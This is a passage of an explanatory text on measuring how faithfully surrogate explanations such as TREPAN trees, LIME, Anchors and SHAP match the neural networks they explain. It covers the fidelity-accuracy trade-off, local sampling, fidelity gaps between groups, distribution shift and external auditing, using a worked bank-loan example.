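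| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the difference on promoters wasn't statistically significant. Imitating the network therefore produced better trees for the original task than learning from the true labels did. *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) gives the usual explanation that a well-trained network has smoothed out irregularities in the data, so its predictions are better to learn from than the raw examples.

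### Splitting the agreement into four groups

The promoters tree is nearly as accurate as its network, yet it has the lowest fidelity in the table. To see why, we need to know how often the tree and the network are both right and how often they are both wrong. Craven and Shavlik don't report those shares, but when there are only two classes, we can calculate them from the two accuracies and the fidelity.

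Let a be the network's accuracy, b the tree's accuracy and F the fidelity. With only two classes, two models that are both wrong must have given the same wrong answer, so they count as a match. Whenever the models disagree, exactly one of them is right. The sum a + b therefore counts the cases that both get right twice and the mismatches once:

a + b = 2 × (both right) + (1 − F)

Rearranging gives

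both right = (F + a + b − 1) / 2

The other shares follow by subtracting the share of cases where both models are right. Both models are wrong on F minus this share, only the network is right on a minus this share, and only the tree is right on b minus this share.

None of the four shares can be negative, which puts limits on F:

|a + b − 1| ≤ F ≤ 1 − |a − b|

For heart disease, the limits are 66.3% and 97.3%, and the actual fidelity of 94.1% is near the upper limit. For promoters, the limits are 78.2% and 97.0%, and the actual fidelity of 85.7% is in the lower half of the range.

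The limits are much wider when both models' accuracies are close to chance. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, applied TREPAN to a network that predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark the next day. The network was right on 61.6% of test days and TREPAN's tree on 60.6%. Those accuracies are compatible with any fidelity from 22% to 99%. The actual fidelity was about 80%, so the models disagreed on roughly one day in five. Each was right on about half of those days, which is why their accuracies were almost equal.

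Here is the full breakdown for the four original datasets:

| Dataset | Both right | Both wrong | Only network right | Only tree right | Share of network's mistakes reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 80.2% | 13.9% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 90% |
| Promoters | 82.0% | 3.8% | 8.6% | 5.6% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 89.0% | 3.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 58% |
| Voting | 89.4% | 6.4% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 83% |

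The last column is "both wrong" divided by the network's error rate. The heart network misclassified about 47 of 303 patients, and the tree made the same mistake on about 42 of them. The promoters network misclassified about 44 of 468 sequences, and the tree reproduced only about 18 of those mistakes. The two trees differ much more on this measure than on fidelity, where the heart tree scores 94.1% and the promoters tree scores 85.7%.

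### Why shared mistakes are the telling cases

When the network is right, a tree can match it by predicting the true label, without having learned anything specific to the network. Any two reasonably accurate models will therefore agree often. If the promoters tree made its mistakes independently of the network's, the two would still agree on 0.906 × 0.876 + 0.094 × 0.124 = 80.5% of sequences, only about five points below the actual fidelity. For heart disease, independent mistakes would give 71.9% agreement, 22 points below the actual fidelity.

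The upper limit on F also helps show whether TREPAN's fidelity depended on its access to the network. C4.5 built its trees without that access. On heart disease, C4.5 was 13.5 points less accurate than the network, so its trees can't have matched the network on more than 86.5% of patients. TREPAN must have got something from the network to reach 94.1%. On promoters, the same calculation allows C4.5 a fidelity of up to 93.8%, so a tree built without the network might have matched it as often as TREPAN's did.

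When the network is wrong, a tree that gives the correct answer mispredicts the network's decision. To match the network's mistakes, the tree usually has to learn some quirk of the network. These mistakes are also the decisions that most need an explanation, such as when the bank's network turns down people who would have repaid.

Shared mistakes aren't conclusive, though. Some patients are so unusual that almost any model would misdiagnose them, and some records may have the wrong label. A useful comparison would be the share of the network's mistakes that a tree trained on the true labels also makes. A surrogate that always approves can score well here, since it reproduces all of the network's mistaken approvals. A tree can also make the same mistake as the network for a different reason.

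In 1993, Towell and Shavlik directly measured how often extracted rules reproduce a network's mistakes. On promoter data, MofN's rules matched 99% of the network's decisions overall but only 10% of its wrong ones. On a second DNA problem, the figures were 93% and 31%. They used training examples, on which the networks made few mistakes, so the percentages for wrong decisions are probably based on few cases.

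Johansson and colleagues provide enough data to repeat the calculation for newer networks. They extracted decision trees from networks trained on 25 two-class datasets. On average, the networks were 80.6% accurate, the trees were 77.9% accurate, and fidelity was 88.3%. These averages imply that the trees reproduced about 77% of the networks' mistakes. The share ranged from 42% on the "iono" dataset to 97% on "haberman". On six of the 25 datasets, the tree was slightly more accurate than the network.

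### Zhou's dilemma

A tree that is more accurate than the network it explains is useful if the bank wants to replace the network. But the tree also misdescribes the network, at least on the cases where the tree is right and the network is wrong. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

His proof needs only one example, in which an input t that the network gets wrong is added to a set of test inputs. If the rules give the network's decision on t, their fidelity rises and their accuracy falls, and if they give the correct decision, the reverse happens. Borrower C in the earlier table of five loans is such an input. The network wrongly rejected C and the rule list did too, which raised the list's fidelity but would lower its accuracy.

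The argument applies only to inputs that the network gets wrong. If the network is right and the tree is wrong, correcting the tree improves both scores. This is the case for 4.3% of patients with the heart tree. Correcting all of them would raise its accuracy from 81.8% to 86.1% and its fidelity from 94.1% to 98.4%. After that, any change that raised one score would lower the other. Reaching 100% fidelity would lower accuracy by 1.6 points, and reaching 100% accuracy would lower fidelity by 13.9 points.

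The upper limit on F turns this into a general rule. For two classes,

F + b ≤ 1 + a

so if the network is right 90% of the time, a tree's fidelity and accuracy can't add up to more than 190%. Perfect fidelity holds the tree's accuracy down to the network's 90%, and perfect accuracy holds its fidelity down to 90%. The better the network, the smaller the conflict.

TREPAN seems to provide an example. Craven later ran an improved version on the same datasets, with up to 31 internal nodes and at least 10,000 inputs considered before each split. On promoters, fidelity rose from 85.7% to 89.1%, but accuracy slipped from 87.6% to 87.4%. That drop is about one sequence in 468 and means nothing by itself, but it is notable that such a large gain in fidelity brought no gain in accuracy. This happened because the tree matched more of the network's mistakes as well as more of its correct answers. The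 share of sequences that both got right rose by 1.6 points, while the share that both got wrong rose by 1.8, and the tree reproduced 59% of the network's mistakes, up from 40%.

Towell and Shavlik had also found that extracted rules could be more accurate than the network. They attributed this to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. Extracting rules discards many small weights, which removes some of the overfitting. Their best evidence is that when they changed the training of the promoter networks to reduce overfitting, the networks became as accurate as the rules. If they are right, making such rules more faithful to the network would mean restoring the overfitting that extraction removed.

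### Choosing one aim

Zhou's remedy is to decide what the rules are for. If the aim is an accurate classifier that people can read, he calls the task rule extraction *using* neural networks. He would then drop fidelity from the four criteria, because the network is only a tool for making good rules. If the aim is to understand the network, he calls the task rule extraction *for* neural networks and would drop accuracy. In that case he thinks rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable, because they can't show how it works. A tree that approves the creditworthy applicants whom the network wrongly rejects would serve the bank's auditors badly.

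Zhou is right that nobody should train a surrogate for a mix of fidelity and accuracy. But the true labels are still useful, because they show where the surrogate matches the network's mistakes. Fidelity alone can't distinguish the heart tree from the promoters tree in that respect. Using the labels this way doesn't conflict with Jacovi and Goldberg's demand to keep them out of tests of faithfulness, because they only sort the cases and the surrogate gets no credit for being right.

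### When the model is an agent

The choice becomes harder when the target model is an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a program that drives a car. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) extends Zhou's argument to such agents. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state of the environment. Usually there is no list of correct actions, so accuracy has no direct equivalent. The closest is value, the expected total reward from following a policy, with later rewards counting for less.

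High value doesn't guarantee high fidelity, or vice versa. If the original agent drives badly, a surrogate that drives well must differ from it. Two policies can also collect the same reward by doing quite different things, so equal value doesn't imply high fidelity. Small mismatches can also build up. If the surrogate brakes slightly later than the original, it ends up in a different position and may then face a situation the original never met. Agreement between the two can therefore depend on whether it is measured in the states the original visits or in those the surrogate visits.

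Bewley complains that researchers often train a surrogate for one of these measures and then judge it by another. He cites his own earlier work, in which he and his colleagues trained decision trees to imitate car-driving policies and then counted crashes. The largest trees matched the original policy on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In another example, Coppens and colleagues (2019) trained a tree to imitate an agent that plays a Mario game. As they made the tree larger, its reward levelled off about 30% below the agent's, and doubling its size from depth six to depth seven brought no improvement.

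Like Zhou, Bewley sees no sensible compromise between training for value and training for fidelity. Researchers should train for value if they want a readable agent that can replace the original, and for fidelity if they want to understand the original. They shouldn't expect a surrogate trained for fidelity to perform well if they let it act.

Craven had already done the second of these with a network that controlled four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. At each decision, a lift could stop at the next floor or carry on. TREPAN produced a four-question tree that matched about 90% of the network's decisions. Most mismatches were in states where the network rated stopping and carrying on about equally, which is reassuring for someone who wants to understand the network. But the match rate doesn't measure how long passengers would wait if the tree ran the lifts.

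### High fidelity without the network's advantage

The same conflict arises when models predict quantities instead of classes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained linear models to imitate neural networks and called the resulting R-squared the linearity score, because it measures how close the network is to a linear model. On an artificial task that no straight line fits, the score was about zero, as expected.

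On a real task, predicting people's medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92. The surrogate looks like a good description of the network, but it predicted the actual costs much less well:

| Model | R-squared against the network's predictions | R-squared against actual costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Linear model trained on actual costs | not given | 0.78 |

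The network is worth using here only because it scores higher than the ordinary linear model, 0.87 to 0.78. The surrogate reproduces most of the network's behaviour but none of that advantage. Eshbaugh attributes the advantage to the nonlinear part of the network, which a linear surrogate has to leave out.

That explains why the surrogate does worse than the network, but not why it does worse than the other linear model, which also has no nonlinear part. If the network's errors had no linear pattern, the best linear fit to its predictions would be the same as the best linear fit to the actual costs. The gap of 0.11 suggests that the network had a systematic error, such as underestimating costs by more as age increased, and that the surrogate reproduced it. If so, the surrogate is less accurate partly because it is faithful, like a tree that reproduces its network's mistakes. Some of the gap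 could also be due to chance, depending on the test sample.

Eshbaugh's other real dataset shows that a surrogate can be equally faithful to a network on two ranges of data, yet less accurate than the network on one and more accurate on the other. He trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and then tested it on the extremes as well. The linearity score was about 0.65 in the middle range and in the top 10% of incomes. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range but 0.086 smaller in the top 10%, because the network's own error had risen from 0.519 to 0.927.

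## Choosing the inputs on which agreement is measured

A fidelity score is an average over a set of inputs, and a different set can give a very different score. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for the Californian housing network had an R-squared of about 0.65 in both the middle range and the top 10% of incomes, but 0.29 in the bottom 10%.

Burger distinguishes the fitting distribution, the population of inputs used to train the surrogate, from the evaluation distribution, the population used to score it. The bank could train its rule list on invented applicants and score it on real ones, or the other way round.

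If the bank scores the list on real applications held back from training, the score estimates how often the list will match f on similar applicants in future. Rare kinds of applicant hardly affect that score. The bank can invent applicants to represent them better, but the score then depends on how it invents them. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) score one surrogate on an evenly spaced grid covering the whole range of the data. They don't recommend this in general, and a grid gives combinations that almost never occur as much weight as common ones. The bank can also test agreement only on inputs that resemble one particular applicant, which makes sense if the explanation is only about that applicant.

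### Fitting a surrogate around one input

A local surrogate has to imitate the target model only near one input. The best-known method for building one is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain why f rejected the applicant with an income of 42,000 and three missed payments, LIME would do this:

1. Make several thousand copies of the application with some of the entries changed.
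2. Run f on each copy z and record the probability f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real application and σ is a width that someone has to choose.
4. Pick a few features and fit a linear model g to them by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))².

The coefficients of g are the explanation. For text, LIME makes the copies by deleting words, and for images by greying out patches.

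With σ = 1, copies at distances of 0.5, 1 and 3 get weights of 0.78, 0.37 and 0.0001, so the last one hardly counts. But LIME's default width is σ = 0.75√n for n features. With 13 features, σ is 2.7 and the copy at distance 3 gets a weight of 0.29. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu argue that such a wide neighbourhood isn't really local.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating an explanation's faithfulness on the same perturbed copies of the input that were used to train it. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also score their surrogates on perturbed copies, but their formula counts every copy equally, while training gives more weight to copies near the input. The score therefore uses a different definition of "local" from the one used in training.

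Shrestha and colleagues show how much the width matters. They tested three methods on 50,000 new samples around each input, drawn so that the test region matched the chosen width. These are the typical errors (root mean squared differences in probability) for a neural network that classifies wines by 13 features:

| Width σ | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
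| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

At the widest setting, LIME does worse than a constant guess of 0.5, which can't be off by more than 0.5. The test region at that width probably extends well beyond LIME's own samples, so the linear model has to extrapolate.

LEMON also fits a linear model, but it samples directly from the region of interest instead of sampling widely and reweighting. It cut LIME's error by 47% on average across all the experiments. HF-LIME, which Shrestha and colleagues propose, combines this sampling with a more flexible surrogate and cut the error by 65%. Both methods had an advantage because they trained on the same kind of samples that the test used, which is fair if the test region is the one people care about.

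### Rules that apply to only some inputs

LIME doesn't specify which inputs its explanations apply to. If missed payments raised one applicant's probability of rejection, a reader can't tell whether they would do the same for someone with twice the income. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposes explaining a decision with a rule that has explicit conditions. One of its rules, for a model that predicts whether loans will go bad, is "if the credit score is 649 or lower, predict a bad loan". This rule makes no prediction for anyone with a higher score.

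Evaluating a rule like this takes two numbers, precision and coverage. Precision is how often the target model's decision matches the rule's when an input meets the rule's conditions. Coverage is the share of all inputs that meet those conditions. Rule 1 on the bank's list, which rejects anyone with two or more missed payments, applied to two of the ten applicants in the earlier table and matched f on both. On that small sample, its precision is 100% and its coverage is 20%.

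To build an anchor, the algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds conditions from the input one at a time. It tests each candidate rule by querying the target model on samples that meet the rule's conditions, and keeps the ten most promising candidates for the next round. A rule qualifies once there is enough statistical confidence that its precision is at least 95%. The algorithm then chooses the qualifying rule with the highest coverage.

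Here are some of the results on separate test data, with the precision of LIME when someone applies each explanation to every test input:

| Task and target model | Anchor precision | Anchor coverage | LIME precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad loans, logistic regression | 99.7% | 28.6% | 80.2% |
| Bad loans, neural network | 96.7% | 16.6% | 77.0% |
| High income, neural network | 95.6% | 7.6% | 79.6% |
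| Reoffending, neural network | 93.4% | 1.1% | 65.7% |

The precision columns alone don't show that anchors are better, because LIME makes a prediction for every input. The researchers also used LIME only where its linear model gave a confident answer, setting the cut-off so that its precision matched that of the anchors. LIME then covered 17.3% of inputs for the income network, more than twice as many as the anchors did, but only 5.4% for the loan network. Neither method was consistently ahead, and LIME had an advantage that a real user wouldn't have, because its cut-off was set using the test data.

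Precision for the reoffending network is slightly below the 95% threshold. The algorithm checks the threshold on its own samples, so it doesn't guarantee the same precision on new people.

Coverage tends to be lowest for borderline decisions. The income model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that decision needed nine conditions, including his race, marital status and occupation. A rule that lists every detail of an input is always precise, but readers can't use it to predict the model's decisions about anyone else.

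### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

Poyiadzi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between three properties: how complex the surrogate is, how well it matches the target model and how much of the input space it covers. The ten applicants from the earlier table show how it works:

| Explanation | Conditions | Coverage | Agreement where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 1 only (missed payments) | 1 | 20% | 100% |
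| Rules 1 and 2 (missed payments, debt) | 2 | 40% | 75% |
| The full list, with the default "approve" | 2 | 100% | 70% |
| The full list with two extra conditions on income | 4 | 100% | 100% |

The extra conditions exempt anyone earning over 80,000 from the debt rule and reject anyone earning under 30,000. They fix all three mismatches, but only because they were written to fit these ten people, so the last score would probably be lower for new applicants.

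Someone explaining a model can fix any two of these properties and see how the third changes. Poyiadzi and colleagues fixed complexity and varied coverage by fitting simple classifiers to circular neighbourhoods of different sizes around one input. Agreement generally rose as the circles shrank, but the explanation also changed. One feature's coefficient was positive in the largest neighbourhood and negative in smaller ones, so the feature favoured different classes depending on the neighbourhood's size. Both explanations can be correct because they describe different regions. The researchers suggest showing people explanations for a range of neighbourhood sizes instead of looking for a single correct one.

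*LIMEtree* shows that a more complex explanation can reach perfect fidelity on a limited set of inputs. If LIME divides an image into eight patches, and each can be shown or hidden, there are only 2⁸ = 256 versions of the image. A decision tree with enough leaves can match the target model on all of them, but this measures its fidelity only on partly greyed-out copies of a single image.

### When a good average hides a local failure

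Suppose we divide the evaluation inputs into regions. The overall disagreement is then

D = Σ wₖDₖ

where wₖ is the share of the inputs that fall in region k and Dₖ is the average disagreement there. TREPAN's node scores added up to the tree's total disagreement in the same way. A region with few inputs has little effect on D, even if it is the region that the explanation is about.

Say the bank builds a local surrogate for one rejected applicant and tests it on 1,000 altered copies of the application:

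| Distance from the applicant | Copies | Mismatches | Mismatch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Middle | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Far | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |

The bank can truthfully report a fidelity of 94.5%, but for people who closely resemble the applicant, the surrogate matches f only 60% of the time, little better than a coin toss. If half the copies had been near the applicant, 30% at middle distance and 20% far away, the same mismatch rates at each distance would have given a fidelity of 76.5%.

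Burger found this pattern in an experiment with artificial data. He trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 inputs to explain where the network's probability was almost exactly 0.5. Around each input, he fitted a surrogate to 3,000 randomly shifted copies and tested it on 4,500 others. The last column below gives the Target-Model Skill, which compares the surrogate with a baseline that always predicts the network's average probability.

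| Distance from the explained input | Share of test copies | Mean squared disagreement | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Disagreement near the explained inputs was about twice the average. At the inputs themselves, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average, so where the network gave 0.5, the surrogate typically gave about 0.3 or 0.7.

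Burger chose inputs on the network's decision boundary, where its output tends to change quickly, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary inputs. His results don't contradict those of Poyiadzi and colleagues, who used similar data and got better agreement in small neighbourhoods. They refitted the surrogate for each neighbourhood size, whereas Burger fitted each surrogate once, to the whole neighbourhood.

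The weighting problem gets much worse with more features. Burger's data had two features, and 4.3% of the copies landed within 0.3 of the explained input. With ten features and the same random shifts, fewer than one copy in 600 million would land that close. A bank that wants to know how well its surrogate predicts the model's decisions near an applicant has to deliberately sample inputs there.

Averaging over many explained inputs can hide failures in the same way. Suppose ten out of 100 local surrogates mismatch f half the time and the rest are perfect. The average mismatch rate is 5%, the same as if all 100 mismatched f 5% of the time. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) therefore sets a limit on acceptable mismatch and counts the share of explanations that reach or exceed it. With a limit of 10%, that share is 10% in the first case and zero in the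 second. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the share with an acceptable local fit, which it calls "coverage". This is different from the coverage of an anchor.

### Test inputs that can't exist

Randomly altered copies may also describe people who couldn't exist. Burger added normally distributed noise, as many perturbation methods do, to five numerical features from the Adult dataset of US census records, including age, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. About 73% of the copies broke a physical constraint, usually because a capital gain or loss was negative, which the dataset's definitions don't allow.

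The figure is so high because most people have no capital gains or losses. Noise added to a zero is negative half the time, so at least one of the two values is negative in about 75% of copies. Making the noise follow the correlations in the data didn't help (73.2%, compared with 72.9% for independent noise). Resampling real records from similar people eliminated the problem.

These numbers don't apply to LIME in general. Burger ran LIME's own sampler on six features that didn't include capital gains or losses, and only 0.2% of the samples broke a physical constraint. But a detector for unusual records flagged 36% of the samples, compared with 10% of real records it hadn't seen before.

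It is less clear how much unrealistic samples damage a surrogate. Burger explained a model's predictions for 250 people and scored each surrogate on the 50 most similar real people in a held-out set. The mean squared disagreement was 0.0172 with LIME's sampler and 0.0064 with resampled records of similar people. Shuffling each feature separately among those records, which breaks the relationships between features, raised disagreement only to 0.0066. This suggests that LIME's samples did worse mainly because they were spread too widely, rather than because they combined features in odd ways.

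The shuffling changed which feature had the largest coefficient for 20% of people, compared with 8% when Burger only drew a new sample from the same records. Two surrogates can therefore match the target model about equally well but differ in which feature matters most.

### Fidelity for different groups of people

Regions can also be groups of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity by sex or race on four datasets about income, passing the bar exam, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They report both the difference in fidelity between groups and how far the group with the lowest fidelity falls below the average.

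The largest shortfall was on the bar exam data, where fidelity for one racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average when LIME explained a neural network. Fidelity for that group therefore can't have been higher than 79%. The gap was smaller with surrogates that covered the whole dataset, but the worst-served group was still 13.5 points below average with one type and 11.5 with a decision tree. Gaps on the intensive care and reoffending data were much smaller, mostly under three points.

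The group with the least faithful explanations isn't always a minority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity to a neural network differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, and the sex with the lower fidelity was 6.9 points below average. With two groups, this shortfall equals the gap multiplied by the other group's share of the data, so the other group must be about a third of the data. In this dataset that group is women, so the explanations were less faithful for men. This is probably because the network predicts a low income for most women, which makes its decisions about them easier to match.

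SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, but this agreement is guaranteed because its contributions are designed to add up to the model's output for the explained input. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short.

Group gaps matter most when someone uses a surrogate to check a model for discrimination. Suppose f approves 70% of men and 60% of women, while the surrogate approves 70% of both. An auditor who sees only the surrogate will find no difference. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the amount hidden equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups. Here the surrogate's approval rate is right for men and ten points too high for women, so it hides the ten-point gap. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a surrogate can mismatch f often for one group without distorting that group's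 approval rate. The bank should therefore report the mismatch rate and the direction of the mismatches for each group.

Balagopalan and colleagues reduced the gaps but did not remove them. They retrained LIME with more weight on the examples it had got wrong, but *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) points out that this helped only when the target model was a neural network, and on only three of the four datasets. Training decision trees on equal numbers of examples from each group mostly didn't help.

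Later work has found similar differences in other kinds of explanation. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tests language classifiers on pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "he" and "she", and reports gender differences in faithfulness. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studies explanations written by language models. Certain feature values triggered the language models' errors regardless of a person's group, but those values were more common in some groups than in others. The same could happen with the bank's rule list. If it handles short credit histories badly, it will have lower fidelity for young applicants and recent immigrants, even though it uses neither age nor nationality.

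### When the inputs change

A fidelity score measured on last year's applicants may not hold for next year's. Suppose income and credit limit were perfectly correlated among last year's applicants. The network rejects everyone with a below-average credit limit, and the surrogate rejects everyone with a below-average income, so they agree on every applicant. If the bank then expands into a market where the two are unrelated, and half the applicants are below average on each, agreement falls to 50%. This example is adapted from *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020).

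Their remedy is to train the surrogate to minimise an upper bound on its worst average error over a set of shifted populations, rather than its average error on one population. In each shifted population, a few features have moved by a limited amount. If the bound is small, the surrogate must also respond to changes in single features much as the target model does. The income surrogate would fail this test, because raising someone's credit limit alone can change the network's decision but never the surrogate's.

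They tested this on real shifts, such as between patients from two counties. Their method's fidelity fell substantially less than that of LIME and SHAP, and it was at least as high on the original population. But the method protects only against the kinds of shift included in the set, and people often don't know which shifts to expect.

A catalogue of evaluation measures by DFKI, a German AI research centre, defines a robustness score that compares a surrogate's agreement with the target model before and after the inputs are altered. A small difference counts as robust. A surrogate that matches the target model equally badly in both cases would get a perfect score, so the original fidelity should be reported too.

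### What an outsider can check

So far, whoever scored the surrogate could run the target model on any input they liked. Rejected applicants who pool their information have only their own applications, the bank's decisions and the explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask how many cases such a group would need to check whether the explanations are accurate.

A local explanation can be defined as a region around an input, together with a simple classifier that is supposed to match the target model inside that region. If the model evaluates applications, testing an explanation requires other applicants who fall in the same region. If each region contains one applicant in 1,000, a pool of 10,000 supplies about ten per region, too few to tell a mismatch rate of 10% from one of 20%. Getting 100 per region requires a pool of 100,000.

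Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the group can't, in general, get by with fewer cases by combining rough estimates from many regions. For any method of auditing, there are a model and a set of explanations on which it gives a wrong answer at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the share of people in the smallest region. They also give a method that succeeds with about that many, so the number of cases needed depends mainly on the size of the regions.

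For models with many features, the regions may have to be tiny. In one constructed example, the inputs lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. For any input on the outer sphere, a linear explanation over a ball-shaped region either mismatches the model at least a sixth of the time or covers no more than 3^(1−d) of the inputs, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one input in 20,000 with ten features and one in 69 trillion with 30.

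Explanations may be easier to check on real data than in this example, and the proof concerns the worst case. The anchors for the loan model covered 17% to 29% of applicants, so outsiders could check them with a modest number of cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg agree that anchors can be auditable on tables with few features, but they expect explanations of image classifiers to be far too local to audit. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP, whose explanations don't specify a region.

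They conclude that a useful audit of such models needs someone with more access, such as a regulator who can examine the model itself. A regulator who can run the bank's network could invent as many applicants inside a region as the test requires, but would have to make sure that such applicants could exist.

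## When explanation and model agree on decisions for different reasons

A surrogate can rely on the wrong feature and still match its target model on every applicant until the population changes, as in the example of income and credit limit. A similar case tests both directions of the model assumption that two models make the same decisions if and only if they reason the same way.

In a town with two postcodes, North and South, everyone in North earns at least 40,000 a year and everyone in South earns less. The bank's network, f, approves anyone who earns at least 40,000 and ignores postcode. The bank then trains a decision tree, g, on the network's decisions. Income and postcode separate the approvals from the rejections equally well, so the training algorithm could split on either, and it happens to split on postcode.

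| Applicant | Income | Postcode | f | g | Match? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 55,000 | North | approve | approve | yes |
| Q | 31,000 | South | reject | reject | yes |
| R | 47,000 | North | approve | approve | yes |
| S | 24,000 | South | reject | reject | yes |
| T (new) | 60,000 | South | approve | reject | no |

Fidelity is 100% on past applicants, however many of them the bank tests. Then T moves to South and applies.

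### What a mismatch proves and what a match doesn't

The mismatch proves that the tree is wrong about T, because a network that rejected people for living in South would have rejected T.

The tree could still be right about Q despite the mismatch, because a network that approved everyone earning 60,000 or more and decided the rest by postcode would have made the same five decisions. To check, the bank can change Q's postcode to North, keep the income the same and run both models again. The tree now approves Q and f still rejects, so f's rejection of Q didn't depend on postcode.

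The matches are much weaker evidence. Applicants P to S fit the income rule and the postcode rule equally well, as would another 4,000 like them. The second half of the assumption, that the same decisions imply the same reasoning, is false here. Only an input that breaks the correlation between income and postcode can distinguish the two rules.

Agreement on every possible input would be much better evidence. If g matched f on all combinations of income and postcode, g couldn't be ignoring income. But this agreement still wouldn't show that the two models compute their decisions in the same way. Two programs can always agree on whether a number is even, though one looks at the last digit and the other divides by two and checks for a remainder. An applicant probably doesn't care about this difference, but an engineer who wants to modify the network might.

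This also weakens the corollary that an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg cite Wiegreffe and Pinter, who showed how to train models that copy another model's decisions but have different explanations. By the corollary, such cases would discredit the explanation method. But a method that gave "income" for f and "postcode" for g would be right about both, even though the two models agree on every past applicant.

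### External and internal fidelity

*Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of fidelity, following earlier work by Messalas and colleagues. External fidelity, the usual meaning of "fidelity", is agreement between the explanation and the model on outputs, while internal fidelity is agreement on the reasons for those outputs. The postcode tree has perfect external fidelity on past applicants but no internal fidelity.

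One way to measure internal fidelity is to explain both models with the same method and compare the explanations. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values* (Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris, 2019) introduced a score for this called Top j Similarity. In the typical version, as described by Dembinsky and colleagues, the bank would run SHAP on f and g for the same applicants, list the k features that contribute most to each model's output, and average the overlap between the two lists.

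SHAP replaces some of an applicant's entries with background values, such as those of a typical applicant, and records how the output changes. For Q, this can produce a South postcode with a higher income, a combination no past applicant had. Changing the income affects only f and changing the postcode affects only g, so the top feature is income for f and postcode for g, and the overlap at k = 1 is zero.

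Like agreement on decisions, overlap needs a baseline. Suppose there are five features and k is 3. If the models share two of their top three features, the overlap is 67%, but two random sets of three would overlap by 60% on average. With 50 features, the random average is only 6%. Overlap also ignores the order of the features, so some researchers use a rank correlation instead.

Another approach uses counterfactuals. A counterfactual here is the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision. For Q, f's counterfactual is earning 9,000 more, and g's is moving to North. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a measure that compares the counterfactuals from the two models, and they credit it to Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*. The measure in that paper, prescriptivity, is slightly different. It finds the nearest point x′ at which the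 surrogate's output is exactly 0.5, the borderline between the two decisions, and runs the target model there. The score is

1 − |f(x′) − 0.5| / 0.5

with a minimum of 0. In one example, a neural network gives a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart-risk score of 0.81. A linear model built from SHAP's output implies that changing three features, including cutting her systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, would bring the risk down to 0.5. The network gives about 0.49 for the altered patient, so the score is about 0.98. Amparore and colleagues chose this patient because the explanation worked well for her.

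For Q, the tree's implied advice is to move house. The score would be 0.2 if f's estimate of Q's default probability stayed at 0.9 after the move, and also 0.2 if the estimate fell to 0.1, even though the advice would then have worked. This is because the formula penalises overshooting the borderline as much as undershooting it. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) criticises the measure for depending on the chosen borderline and compares the full set of class probabilities instead.

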